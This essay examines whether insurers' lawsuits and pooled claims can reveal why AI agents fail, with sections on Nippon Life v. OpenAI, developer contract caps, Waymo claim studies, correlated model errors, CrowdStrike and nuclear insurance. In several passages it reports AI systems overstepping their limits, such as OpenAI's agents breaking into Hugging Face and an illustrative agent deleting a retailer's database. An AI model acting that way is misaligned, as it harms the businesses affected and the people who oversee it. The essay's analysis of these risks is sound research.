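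In the nearest case, an insurer is suing over its own costs. Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois in March 2026 (Nippon Life, 2026). According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, a woman settled a claim for disability benefits in January 2024 and wanted to reopen it a year later, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT then helped her challenge the settlement, and that the insurer had to deal with a stream of court filings.

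Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, practicing law without a license and abusing the legal process. The claim is the insurer's own, so this isn't subrogation. Its task is easier in one respect than the retailer's insurer's would be, because it is suing over what ChatGPT did for somebody else, so OpenAI can't simply rely on a liability cap in a contract between the two companies.

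If the case continues, discovery might show what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT's legal advice. But the court may never need to know why the model gave this advice, because much of the dispute is about whether a chatbot can practice law under an Illinois statute from the 1800s written for unlicensed people. Kalish thinks a 1917 law about corporations would have been a more natural choice. In May OpenAI asked the judge to end the suit, arguing that users are responsible for misusing ChatGPT (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The case was still pending in October.

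### What developers' contracts allow

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard contracts would cap what the retailer's insurer could recover at one year's fees. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, labels Anthropic's clause as rare in *Limitation of Liability and Warranty Disclaimer*, having found it on 3 of 325 platforms. The low count probably reflects how the service sorts clauses, since software suppliers have capped their liability for decades.

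Anthropic filed papers in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the papers disclose uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's losses without a limit on the amount. If one applied to a policyholder's loss, an insurer that took over the policyholder's rights might recover everything it had paid.

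The indemnities in developers' standard terms mostly concern copyright. They protect a customer if an author sues because the model reproduced a passage from the author's book, but they don't cover a retailer whose database has disappeared. They also reduce the need for investigation, because the insurer only has to show that the developer promised to cover that kind of claim, not how the passage got into the model's output.

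The same filing mentions a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. The loss is very large by the standards of AI insurance, but it arose from how the company obtained books for training. An insurer that studied the claim would learn to ask developers where their data came from, but would learn nothing about why agents delete things.

Contracts can also split responsibility among suppliers. In its terms for schools, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for features that other companies provide through its service. If the retailer's agent had used another company's database tool under a similar clause, the insurer might first have to establish whether the model sent a wrong command or the tool mishandled a correct one. This is one of the few cases where a contract gives the insurer a reason to investigate the cause closely. The finding would matter to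 other users of the same tool, though the insurer could stop investigating once it knew which company to sue.

The school terms also let Anthropic use any feedback without owing the customer anything. If a school reports a fault, the company may well fix it, but the clause doesn't entitle the school to an explanation. Unless a customer has negotiated better terms, a developer can learn from its customers' failures without telling them what it found.

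Standard terms from both Anthropic and OpenAI allow an expert to replay the deletion, since that is ordinary paid use. They do forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service, which rules out attempts to extract the model's inner workings. If a hacker had tricked the agent into deleting the data, reproducing the trick might break the developer's rules against getting around its safeguards, so the expert might need the developer's permission to show that those safeguards had failed.

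The larger obstacle is that the contracts normally give a customer no right to see the developer's internal tests, training records or reports of similar accidents. Discovery could provide them, but both standard contracts require arbitration, which may allow much less discovery than a court would.

### Driverless cars

Automated driving is the best example of insurers producing reliable knowledge about an AI system. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its insurance claims with those of human drivers. The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix and found no injury claims (Waymo, 2023). The second covered 25.3 million miles, adding Los Angeles and Austin, and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers had (Waymo, 2024).

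| | First study, 3.8 million miles | Second study, 25.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Property-damage claims against Waymo | 3 | 9 |
| Expected from human drivers | about 12 | 78 |
| Injury claims against Waymo | 0 | 2 |
| Expected from human drivers | about 4 | 26 |

The figures for human drivers in the second study came from Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. A baseline of that size is hard for anyone but an insurer to assemble. Waymo also did much better than people driving recent cars with driver-assistance features. This comparison matters because Waymo's cars are newer than the average human-driven car.

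Waymo helped to write both studies, and it profits when people believe its cars are safe. Two injury claims is a small number, and allowing for chance, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. Liability claims are also an imperfect measure of the crashes Waymo caused, because someone may claim for a crash that wasn't its fault or not bother to claim for a small dent that was. Such errors affect the human drivers' figures too, though not necessarily to the same extent. They would have to affect the two groups very differently to explain the gap between nine claims and 78.

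Recovery claims probably supplied some of this data, because an insurer's demand for its money back counts as a liability claim against the other driver or Waymo. If insurers never used subrogation, some of these crashes would be missing from the records. But the researchers only had to count the claims, so no one needed to win a suit or explain a crash.

The studies answer one of the four questions very well, with a public failure rate and a comparison group. They also show that replacing the human driver works as a remedy, at least on the roads where Waymo operates. They don't explain the remaining crashes, and combining data from 25.3 million miles hides any difference between software versions.

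Research on driver assistance gets closer to testing individual precautions. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compare cars that have a feature with similar cars that don't. Automatic emergency braking, combined with a driver warning, roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle in front. In 2024 the two institutes found little evidence that partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches, prevents crashes beyond those that simpler features such as emergency braking already prevent.

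Buyers who pay for extra safety features may be more careful drivers, which could make the features look more effective than they are. But that can't easily explain why one feature does so well and another so poorly. The finding on partial automation is especially useful because carmakers had little reason to publicize it. The institutes didn't need recovery suits for this work. They counted crashes and claims without settling who was to blame for each one.

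An insurer of AI agents would have trouble copying these methods. Miles are a natural measure of how much a car has been used, and crashes are hard to miss, but an agent's work has no such unit. The retailer could count instructions or commands, but one command might look up an address and the next might delete a database. There is also no comparable record of human clerks' work to show how often people delete the wrong data. An insurer could start by asking every customer to log its agents' actions in the same format, including on days when nothing goes wrong.

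### Evaluators whom the developer invites in

Insurers played no part in the most detailed public investigation of an AI incident so far. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three outside investigators began work at OpenAI's offices on July 29 and published their findings on August 26. By comparison, the insurers in the Blackbaud case had only just won the right to continue their suit almost six years after the breach became public.

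OpenAI's cooperation was a large part of the reason. Wijk and colleagues spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled its data. Wijk's team also read the agents' raw reasoning, which developers often keep from customers. When they pointed out that the first set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a larger one. It also let them process up to ten times as much text per minute.

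An insurer suing OpenAI would have started with none of this. Its lawyers would have had to request each kind of record, probably without knowing which records existed, and OpenAI's lawyers would have told staff not to talk informally with the other side. Nine researchers who can answer questions on the spot help a great deal when there are more than 1,000 transcripts, many of them millions of words long.

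The work was also expensive. The investigators took no fee from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 in free credits to run its models. That is twice what the retailer's insurer paid out for the deleted database, before expert or legal fees. Only a very large claim, or many small ones combined, would justify such an investigation as a way to recover money.

The investigators spent most of the credits on AI agents that read the transcripts, because people could not have read them in the time available. These agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for a while. They were open about this, which makes their report more credible. In a lawsuit, the other side's expert would use every such admission, so an insurer's expert might prefer a narrower question whose answer a person could check by hand.

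Access by invitation also has drawbacks. OpenAI chose which dates the inquiry covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators gave the company more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version. It also removed some context about how it had trained one of the models, which another developer would want to know. Wijk and colleagues say they made some decisions about the text partly out of concern that companies would be discouraged from inviting outsiders in.

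An insurer with a court order would not depend on the developer's goodwill, and a judge would decide what the developer could withhold. The insurer could ask about training and about the earlier incidents that OpenAI left out of the inquiry. But it would be suing to recover its losses, so it would have less reason to publish the answers than a group such as METR, which exists to publish findings about dangerous behavior in AI systems. Courts also often let companies keep trade secrets out of the public record.

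Expertise is another problem. Anthropic warns in its share filing that insurers may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so this is weak evidence by itself. An insurer could hire experts, but few people know how to investigate a frontier model, and many of them work for developers or for groups that rely on developers' cooperation.

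According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to become routine, with companies systematically logging incidents and looking for the causes of the worst ones, and independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers. Like the boiler inspectors' records, a shared log would include faults that never led to a claim. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the same share filing that Anthropic is willing to let evaluators work inside the company even if its competitors don't.

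Governments can also sue AI developers. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in, accusing it of developing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards (Novak Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*). The state isn't OpenAI's customer in this dispute, so a cap on a customer's damages doesn't limit its claim, and it has more reason than an insurer to care about what the public learns. But the suit may also discourage disclosure. OpenAI let outsiders publish a detailed account of what its agents had done, and less than three months later the state sued it over the same events. Another developer's lawyers might advise against allowing such an account.

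An insurer could try to get the benefits of an invitation without a lawsuit by making a developer's cover depend on letting independent evaluators in after any serious incident and publishing what they found. The insurer would have bargaining power because the developer would want the cover. But as the developer's liability insurer, it would have to pay if the published findings helped somebody else to sue.

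## Correlated failures: when one fault causes many claims

The retailer's deleted database has so far been one company's accident, but if the fault lay in the model, other businesses using that model might lose data in the same week. Insurers fear these correlated losses, in which one cause harms many policyholders at once. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who says insurers can't afford an AI developer's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Such losses make it harder for an insurer to learn how often AI agents fail, but they can also involve enough money to justify finding out why.

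### Why losses may arrive together

A developer can change a hosted model for all its customers at once. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members discussed how little control firms may have over such changes, which often come at short notice. A developer can also retire a model, forcing many businesses to switch at about the same time. The shared fault may also be in other software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions a vulnerability that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce and could have leaked customer records.

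Insurers already cover some correlated losses, such as hurricane damage, but they can see a hurricane coming and measure its wind speed. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI model's failure has no such outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

The number of customers one bad update would reach depends partly on how concentrated the market is. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that three developers receive 95% of what businesses spend on access to models through an API, which lets a company's software use a hosted model. Any two of those dollars picked at random would have about a 41% chance of going to the same developer, up from 28% in 2025. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which ranks first in its figures. Two other counts give a different picture. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payments by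 American businesses that are customers of the spending platform Ramp. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for running agents.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business API spending (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of businesses that paid the company in October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |
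| Share of companies using it as their main agent platform (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

An insurer of retailers should care more about how many policyholders use a model than about how much they spend, because spending reflects a few very large customers. By Kharazian's count, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from this group. 56.8% of the businesses paid any AI company, so at least half of those that did must have paid both OpenAI and Anthropic.

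Using models from two developers provides some protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another developer. That helps if the first model stops responding. It wouldn't have protected the retailer's database, because the agent was responding normally when it deleted it, so nothing would have triggered a switch to the backup.

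### Different models, same mistakes

An insurer might spread its risk by covering customers of several AI developers, but this works less well if the developers' models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

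Later studies found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Using models from different developers may not reduce shared errors much. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average correlation of 0.53 between the errors of models from the same developer and 0.46 between those from different developers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 math problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, the expected share was only 2.3%. An insurer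 that knew how often two models fail together could still underestimate how often all of them fail together.

These results come from tests in which every model answered the same questions. Two retailers' agents get different instructions and work on different databases, so a weakness that their models share will usually cause losses at different times, if it causes any. But an attacker could cause losses on the same day with a malicious instruction that works on several developers' models. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss.

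Insured losses are therefore probably much less correlated than test errors, though nobody appears to have measured the correlation between losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that nobody systematically tracks what share of working agents depends on the same three developers. An insurer could start by asking every customer which model it uses.

### How correlation hides the failure rate

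Even a small correlation makes a large collection of policies much less informative. Suppose an insurer has n policies, each with the same chance of a loss, and that the correlation between the losses of any two is r. If r is 0, one policyholder's loss says nothing about another's. If r is 1, either everybody has a loss or nobody does. For estimating how often losses happen, the policies are worth this many independent ones:

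n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Statisticians call the result the effective sample size. With 1,000 policies and r = 0.05, it is about 20. Selling more policies barely raises it, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 here. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models provided only as much information as 2.18 independent ones.

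Suppose that 1,000 insured retailers have 30 claims in a normal year, but one year in 20, on average, a model update goes wrong and they have 230. The long-run average is 40 claims a year, and r is about 0.05. An insurer with five years of records has a 77% chance of having no bad year in them. In that case, its records would show a steady 30 claims a year, and it would set its premiums too low with no sign of the mistake.

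More years of data would help, but the models would change in the meantime. If the insurer finds out which claims share a cause, it can estimate the rate of ordinary accidents quite accurately from the 30 claims a year and treat bad updates as a separate risk. It will still know little about how often bad updates happen.

### How correlation can pay for an investigation

Now suppose a bad update makes agents delete data at 97 insured retailers, each of which pays the developer $2,000 a month. The developer's contract caps each retailer's claim at $24,000. One insurer covers all 97 and has paid each more than $24,000. It could spend $600,000 on a single investigation and suit, with a 60% chance of winning. The table compares this with the cost of investigating and suing over one retailer's loss.

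| | One retailer | 97 retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Most the insurer can win | $24,000 | $2,328,000 |
| Expected award | $14,400 | $1,396,800 |
| Cost of investigation and suit | $90,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected net return | −$75,600 | $796,800 |

No single claim was worth pursuing, but together they have an expected profit of about $0.8 million. The insurer breaks even at 42 claims. It can also afford a much better investigation than it could for a single claim. Spending $400,000 of the budget on forensic work would match what the outside investigators at OpenAI used in credits.

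The profit depends on several conditions. If 20 insurers covered about five retailers each, none could justify the cost alone, so they would have to agree to share it. If the contracts required a separate $10,000 arbitration for each retailer, on top of $400,000 for the forensic work, the expected profit would fall to about $27,000. The calculation also assumes that the made-whole rule lets the insurer keep what it wins.

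A shared fault can also show which precautions work. Suppose the bad update reached 300 insured retailers whose agents' passwords gave broad access and 100 whose agents' passwords gave narrow access, and that 95 of the first group and two of the second lost data. The insurer could compare the groups without suing anybody. The comparison would be fairer than one between accidents from different years and models, because all 400 retailers faced the same fault at the same time. But retailers that restrict access may also be more careful in other ways.

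### NotPetya

Two large computer failures show how this has worked in practice. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malware known as NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware spread through the networks of multinational companies and made their computers unusable. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Industry estimates put insurers' share at roughly $3 billion, much of it under property policies not written with cyberattacks in mind.

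Insurers do not appear to have recovered any of this money. The Russian government was not going to pay, and M.E.Doc came from a small family business that could not have paid. Some insurers instead disputed their own customers' claims. Merck, a drug company, claimed $1.4 billion, and its insurers argued that their war exclusions applied. New Jersey courts disagreed, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. That dispute was about who had launched the attack and what the policies meant, so it gave the insurers little reason to study how companies could have stopped the software from spreading.

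Within little more than a week of the attack, Microsoft and security companies such as ESET and Cisco had already explained how NotPetya got in and spread. A free patch for one of the flaws it used had been available for three months before the attack, though NotPetya also stole passwords to reach patched computers.

The main effect on insurers was on the wording of their policies. Leung and colleagues report that Lloyd's required property policies to state by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses. The steepest rise in cyber premiums came later, with the surge in ransomware. With clearer wording, insurers knew which losses they would have to pay, but the wording didn't make those losses less likely.

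### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This is a closer parallel to a bad model update because one supplier's mistake, not an attack, hit thousands of businesses at once.

Estimates of insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage ranged between about $300 million and $1.5 billion. Many policies paid only after an outage had lasted several hours, and K&L Gates' *CrowdStrike IT Outage Wave of Business Interruption Claims Expected* (2024) warned that coverage for outages not caused by an attack depended on each policy's terms. Cyber premiums continued to fall over the following months.

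CrowdStrike published the cause itself, releasing a first explanation within five days and a detailed one within three weeks. The update made the software look for a 21st item of data when it had received only 20. According to ASIS's *Delta Air Lines Launches Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike Over July Outage*, the company blamed a flaw in its testing software, which should have caught the mistake. CrowdStrike had a strong reason to explain quickly, because its customers had to decide whether to keep using its software.

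Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike that October, claiming $500 million in losses from what it called "untested and faulty updates" (Berg, 2024, *Delta Says CrowdStrike Must Pay For Catastrophic IT Outage*). Delta sued as a customer, and no insurer appears to have publicly recovered money from CrowdStrike. According to the law firm Ogier, CrowdStrike said its contract limited its liability to "single-digit millions". That would be less than 2% of Delta's claim.

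The suit could still reveal why some customers lost more than others, which CrowdStrike's report did not explain. CLM, an association of claims professionals, notes that Delta's disruption lasted more than five days, while United reported three. Microsoft blamed Delta's aging systems. Other airlines would benefit from knowing whether Microsoft is right, and a defendant has a strong motive to find out, because it can use a customer's mistakes to reduce what it owes. CLM expected discovery in such cases to be expensive, slow and invasive. A recovery suit over a bad model update might likewise lead the developer to investigate why some retailers lost far more than others.

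The technical causes of NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage were public long before an insurer could have got them through discovery. Very large failures attract so much attention that a pooled suit may add little to what is already known. But outsiders could examine NotPetya and CrowdStrike's update because copies were on the victims' computers. A hosted AI model stays with its developer, so the developer could give customers a vague explanation that nobody else can check.

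Insurers could probably add the most knowledge when a shared fault goes unnoticed. If 97 retailers lose data over three months, each may think its own staff made a mistake. Nobody reports an outage, and the developer may face no pressure to explain. An insurer that covers all 97 might be the first to see the pattern, as State Farm was among the first to see one in Firestone tire failures.

### Exclusions for widespread events

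An insurer can pool claims only if it has paid them, and many insurers are trying to avoid paying for widespread failures. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they currently manage this risk by excluding large outages at AI developers and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The paper recommends that insurers exclude failures of AI developers' models while such failures remain uninsurable. Leung and colleagues studied 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that publicly offers to cover the combined losses that one model's failure could cause across many insurers. The researchers expect more exclusions for failures at AI developers and special limits on these combined losses.

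Broader exclusions have the same effect. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. If such an exclusion applied to the 97 retailers, each would have a $24,000 claim too small to pursue on its own. The retailers could try to combine their claims in a class action, but the developer's arbitration clause might prevent it.

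Insurers have good reason to exclude widespread failures from coverage, even though a suit could best pay for an investigation in these cases. If an insurer pays 97 claims of $200,000 each, or $19.4 million in total, a $0.8 million profit from suing offsets only a small part of that.

A low limit for shared failures would be a compromise. If the insurer paid each retailer up to $24,000, it would risk only $2.3 million and could in principle recover all of it. But the retailers would have large uninsured losses, and a strict made-whole rule would give them the first claim on any money recovered. So the policies would have to let the insurer keep enough of the award to cover its costs, where the law allows.

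### When the developer can't pay

A suit is also worth less if the defendant might run out of money. If a bad update cost 10,000 businesses $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion. CSIS reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) says that the largest AI companies can't buy as much cover as they want, and that some have considered setting aside investors' money.

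The caps in developers' contracts make this less likely to matter. At $24,000 each, 10,000 claims would come to $240 million, which is less than OpenAI's insurance cover. Without the caps, a large developer could probably still pay a good part of $2 billion, since Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Suing could also be worthwhile for the insurer of the 97 retailers even if it collected much less than full payment. With uncapped claims worth $19.4 million, a 0.6 chance of winning and 15 cents collected on the dollar, it could expect to recover about $1.7 million, nearly three times the cost of the suit.

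The danger is greater with a small company that builds agents on somebody else's model. One bad update could bankrupt it. The insurers might then recover nothing, the company's engineers would find other jobs, and the evidence in its logs could be lost unless somebody paid to preserve it.

### Leaving the market

Insurers may also stop covering AI agents after a bad year. In the earlier example, an insurer that expected 30 claims in a year receives 230. Its managers would have to decide within months whether to renew its policies, long before a suit could reach discovery. Excluding AI would be the quickest way to avoid another year like that.

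An insurer that left the AI insurance market could still sue to recover what it had paid, and it might need the money more than before. But it would no longer have underwriters covering AI who could use the lawsuit's findings.

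## Rare catastrophes: what insurers can learn without claims

A bad model update that hit 97 retailers would at least give an insurer 97 claims to compare. The AI failures that people fear most, such as a system that shuts down a power grid or helps somebody make a biological weapon, have not happened, so insurers have no claims to study. Insurers call the danger of very rare, very large losses "tail risk". To help prevent the first catastrophe, they would have to learn about this risk without recovery suits.

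Even after a catastrophe, an insurer would have only a modest financial reason to investigate. Suppose an AI system causes a blackout that costs $100 billion. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so the insurer of one victim might pay $50 million and sue the developer for the same amount. If the developer has $10 billion to divide among everyone it harmed, it can pay ten cents on the dollar. With a 60% chance of winning, the insurer could expect to recover $3 million before costs. That would pay for a decent investigation, but governments would surely investigate too, with more money and stronger powers.

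Policy limits also weaken an insurer's interest in prevention. If the chance of such a blackout is 1% a year and a research program would halve it, the program would save society an average of $500 million a year, but would save an insurer with one $50 million policy at stake only $250,000.

### How little a clean record proves

An insurer could treat each year without a catastrophe as evidence that the risk is small. The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, estimates how many such years it would need. If each company has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of n company-years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that a company's yearly risk is below 1%, an insurer therefore needs about 300 company-years without a catastrophe.

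| Yearly risk to rule out | Loss-free company-years needed | Years needed with five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 6 |
| 1% | 300 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 600 |

Four years without a catastrophe at any of five developers would rule out only a yearly risk above roughly 15% per developer. Even this is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that accidents at different developers are independent. AI models change quickly, so a year without a catastrophe in 2026 would be little evidence about the risk in 2030. Models from different developers also share weaknesses, so their accidents may be linked.

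Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, gives an example from nuclear power, where the usual unit is the reactor-year, or one reactor running for one year. Going 500 reactor-years without a catastrophe doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in 500. If the true rate were 1 in 300, there would still be a 19% chance of seeing no catastrophe in that period.

### Why an insurer might look for dangers anyway

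Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers can't price large, rare risks from past claims, so they have to work out how an accident could happen and inspect their customers to see whether it might. The potential losses are also too large for one company, so insurers have to pool their money. Trout expects a pool to fund more research because it avoids the spillover problem.

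This is plausible if the insurers have enough at stake. Suppose a pool covers five developers for $2 billion each, and each has a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe that uses up its policy. Halving that risk would save the pool $50 million a year on average, which would pay for many engineers. But an insurer that can't measure a risk can also exclude it from coverage, which is much cheaper.

### How nuclear insurers work

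American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without insurance, and private insurers would cover only $60 million of the harm an accident might do to the public. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy insurance and limited their liability to $560 million per accident. The government agreed to cover the remaining $500 million. Insurers provided their share through a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which became the only seller of this liability cover.

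The pool's engineers inspect each plant and share their findings and recommendations with its operator. They also give the plant an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the reports of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and with a private safety index kept by the industry. So the insurers' engineers seem able to recognize badly run plants. The correlation doesn't show that they find problems other inspectors miss, or that the surcharges prevent accidents.

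Nuclear operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers their own losses, such as the cost of buying electricity while a damaged reactor is shut down. In 1981 it could charge its members up to five extra years of premiums after an accident, so each operator had a financial reason to care how the others ran their plants. The mutual requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

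Recovery suits had little to do with this. The law channels the public's claims to the plant's operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, which largely prevents the operator's liability insurer from recovering its money from the supplier. This rule doesn't cover damage to the plant itself, and the owner of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania did sue its reactor's maker after the 1979 accident. But the liability pool inspects plants mainly because it would have to pay for an accident, whoever was to blame.

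It is much harder to say how much the insurers made nuclear power safer. *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), an NRC staff analysis sent to the agency's chairman, found that the risk of reactor core damage had fallen substantially since the 1970s. Backup cooling systems had become five to 100 times more reliable, control rooms were easier to use, and operators trained on simulators. The staff gave most of the credit to regulation and some to INPO, but concluded that nobody could measure how much each had contributed. The memo does not mention insurers. The NRC's staff were not neutral judges of regulation, however, and the mutual may deserve some indirect credit for making its members join INPO. Still, the nuclear record shows only that insurers will inspect plants without any prospect of recovering their losses. It does not show that their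 inspections prevented a meltdown.

### One accident in 400 reactor-years

Trout claims that nuclear insurers understood the risk better than the government did, but the evidence for this is uncertain. In 1975 the government's Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. According to Trout, insurers' premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, and later accident data showed that the insurers were more accurate. But the 1992 NRC memo that Trout cites for those data compares the 1970s with the 1980s, not insurers with the government, and Taylor warns that its absolute figures are very uncertain.

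The figure of 400 comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a study for the NRC. They worked backward from premiums. For the pool's property insurance, the calculation was roughly:

chance of a maximum loss = premium × share left after expenses × share of losses due to the largest accidents ÷ policy limit

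The highest premium was $1.75 million a year, and the policy limit was $300 million. About 70% of the premium was left after expenses, and the largest accidents made up 75% of losses. Together, these figures imply a yearly chance of about 1 in 327 of an accident that reaches the policy limit. The lowest premium, $1 million, implies 1 in 571. After allowing for investment income and refunds, and doing a similar calculation for liability insurance, Chernick and colleagues estimated about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

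But these premiums were for 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. By then American reactors of the standard type had run for 517 reactor-years and had one accident of this kind. An insurer could have got close to 1 in 400 by dividing one accident by 517 reactor-years. The official study was also a very weak benchmark for the insurers. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) notes that the NRC declared in 1978 that it did not consider the study's overall risk figures reliable.

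The two estimates also describe different events. The insurers' figure is for accidents expensive enough to use up a policy, while the official figure is for melted cores. The official study assumed that major damage to a reactor was much more likely than the accidents it examined.

Premiums from before Three Mile Island are a fairer test. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, examined the price of nuclear liability cover, and Wood extended the calculation. For each million dollars of cover between $40 million and $95 million, insurers charged $1,000 a year, which left $580 for claims. That implies an accident of this size about once in 1,700 reactor-years, while the price for damage of $21 million to $40 million implied one about every 1,060.

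Three Mile Island led to a $25 million settlement after about 500 reactor-years, so Wood judged that the insurers, whose rate implied one such accident in 1,060 reactor-years, had been too optimistic by a factor of two. A single accident can't really distinguish 1 in 500 from 1 in 1,060. It is much stronger evidence against the official study, which implied one accident this costly in 33,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of one within 500 reactor-years was only 1.5%.

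### Knowledge or caution?

A premium shows only that the insurer was willing to provide cover at that price, and the insurer may have thought the risk was far lower than the price implies. According to Wood, the general manager of the nuclear pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. The figure of 1 in 1,700 was based on exactly that price, so it may reflect a minimum fee more than the insurers' view of how risky reactors were.

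Chernick and colleagues assumed that the 1981 premiums included no extra charge for bearing risk. They had some grounds for this, because foreign reinsurers would have paid half of the pool's largest possible loss, and the rest would have cost the American insurers they looked at only about 4% of a year's profits. If the insurers did add a 10% margin, the estimate of the risk would be 10% too high. But the liability premiums were 20 to 60 times higher than the official estimate would have justified, and caution alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

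The longer record is less favorable to the insurers. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors worldwide in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012. Rose and Sweeting (2016) put the rate of core melts at one per 3,704 reactor-years.

| Basis of the estimate | Event | Reactor-years per event |
|---|---|---|
| Official study, 1975 | Core melt | 20,000 |
| Liability premiums, 1973 | $40 million to $95 million of damage to the public | about 1,700 |
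| Premiums, 1981 | Accident large enough to use up a policy | about 400 |
| World record, Raju's count | Core damage | about 1,900 |
| World record, Rose and Sweeting's count | Core melt | 3,704 |

By Raju's count, the insurers' 1981 figure was too pessimistic by a factor of about five, and the government's was too optimistic by a factor of about ten. By Rose and Sweeting's count, the insurers were off by a factor of nine and the government by a factor of five. The insurers were therefore closer on the first count and the government on the second. The insurers may still have been right about American reactors in the 1970s if reactors later became safer, as the NRC's staff believed. But Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents.

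The insurers seem to have known enough to distrust the official odds, which was useful to anyone deciding how much nuclear insurance to require. But the premiums contained no information about what causes accidents. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and knowing that insurers expected one bad accident in 400 or 1,700 reactor-years would not have helped an operator find it.

### Near-accidents

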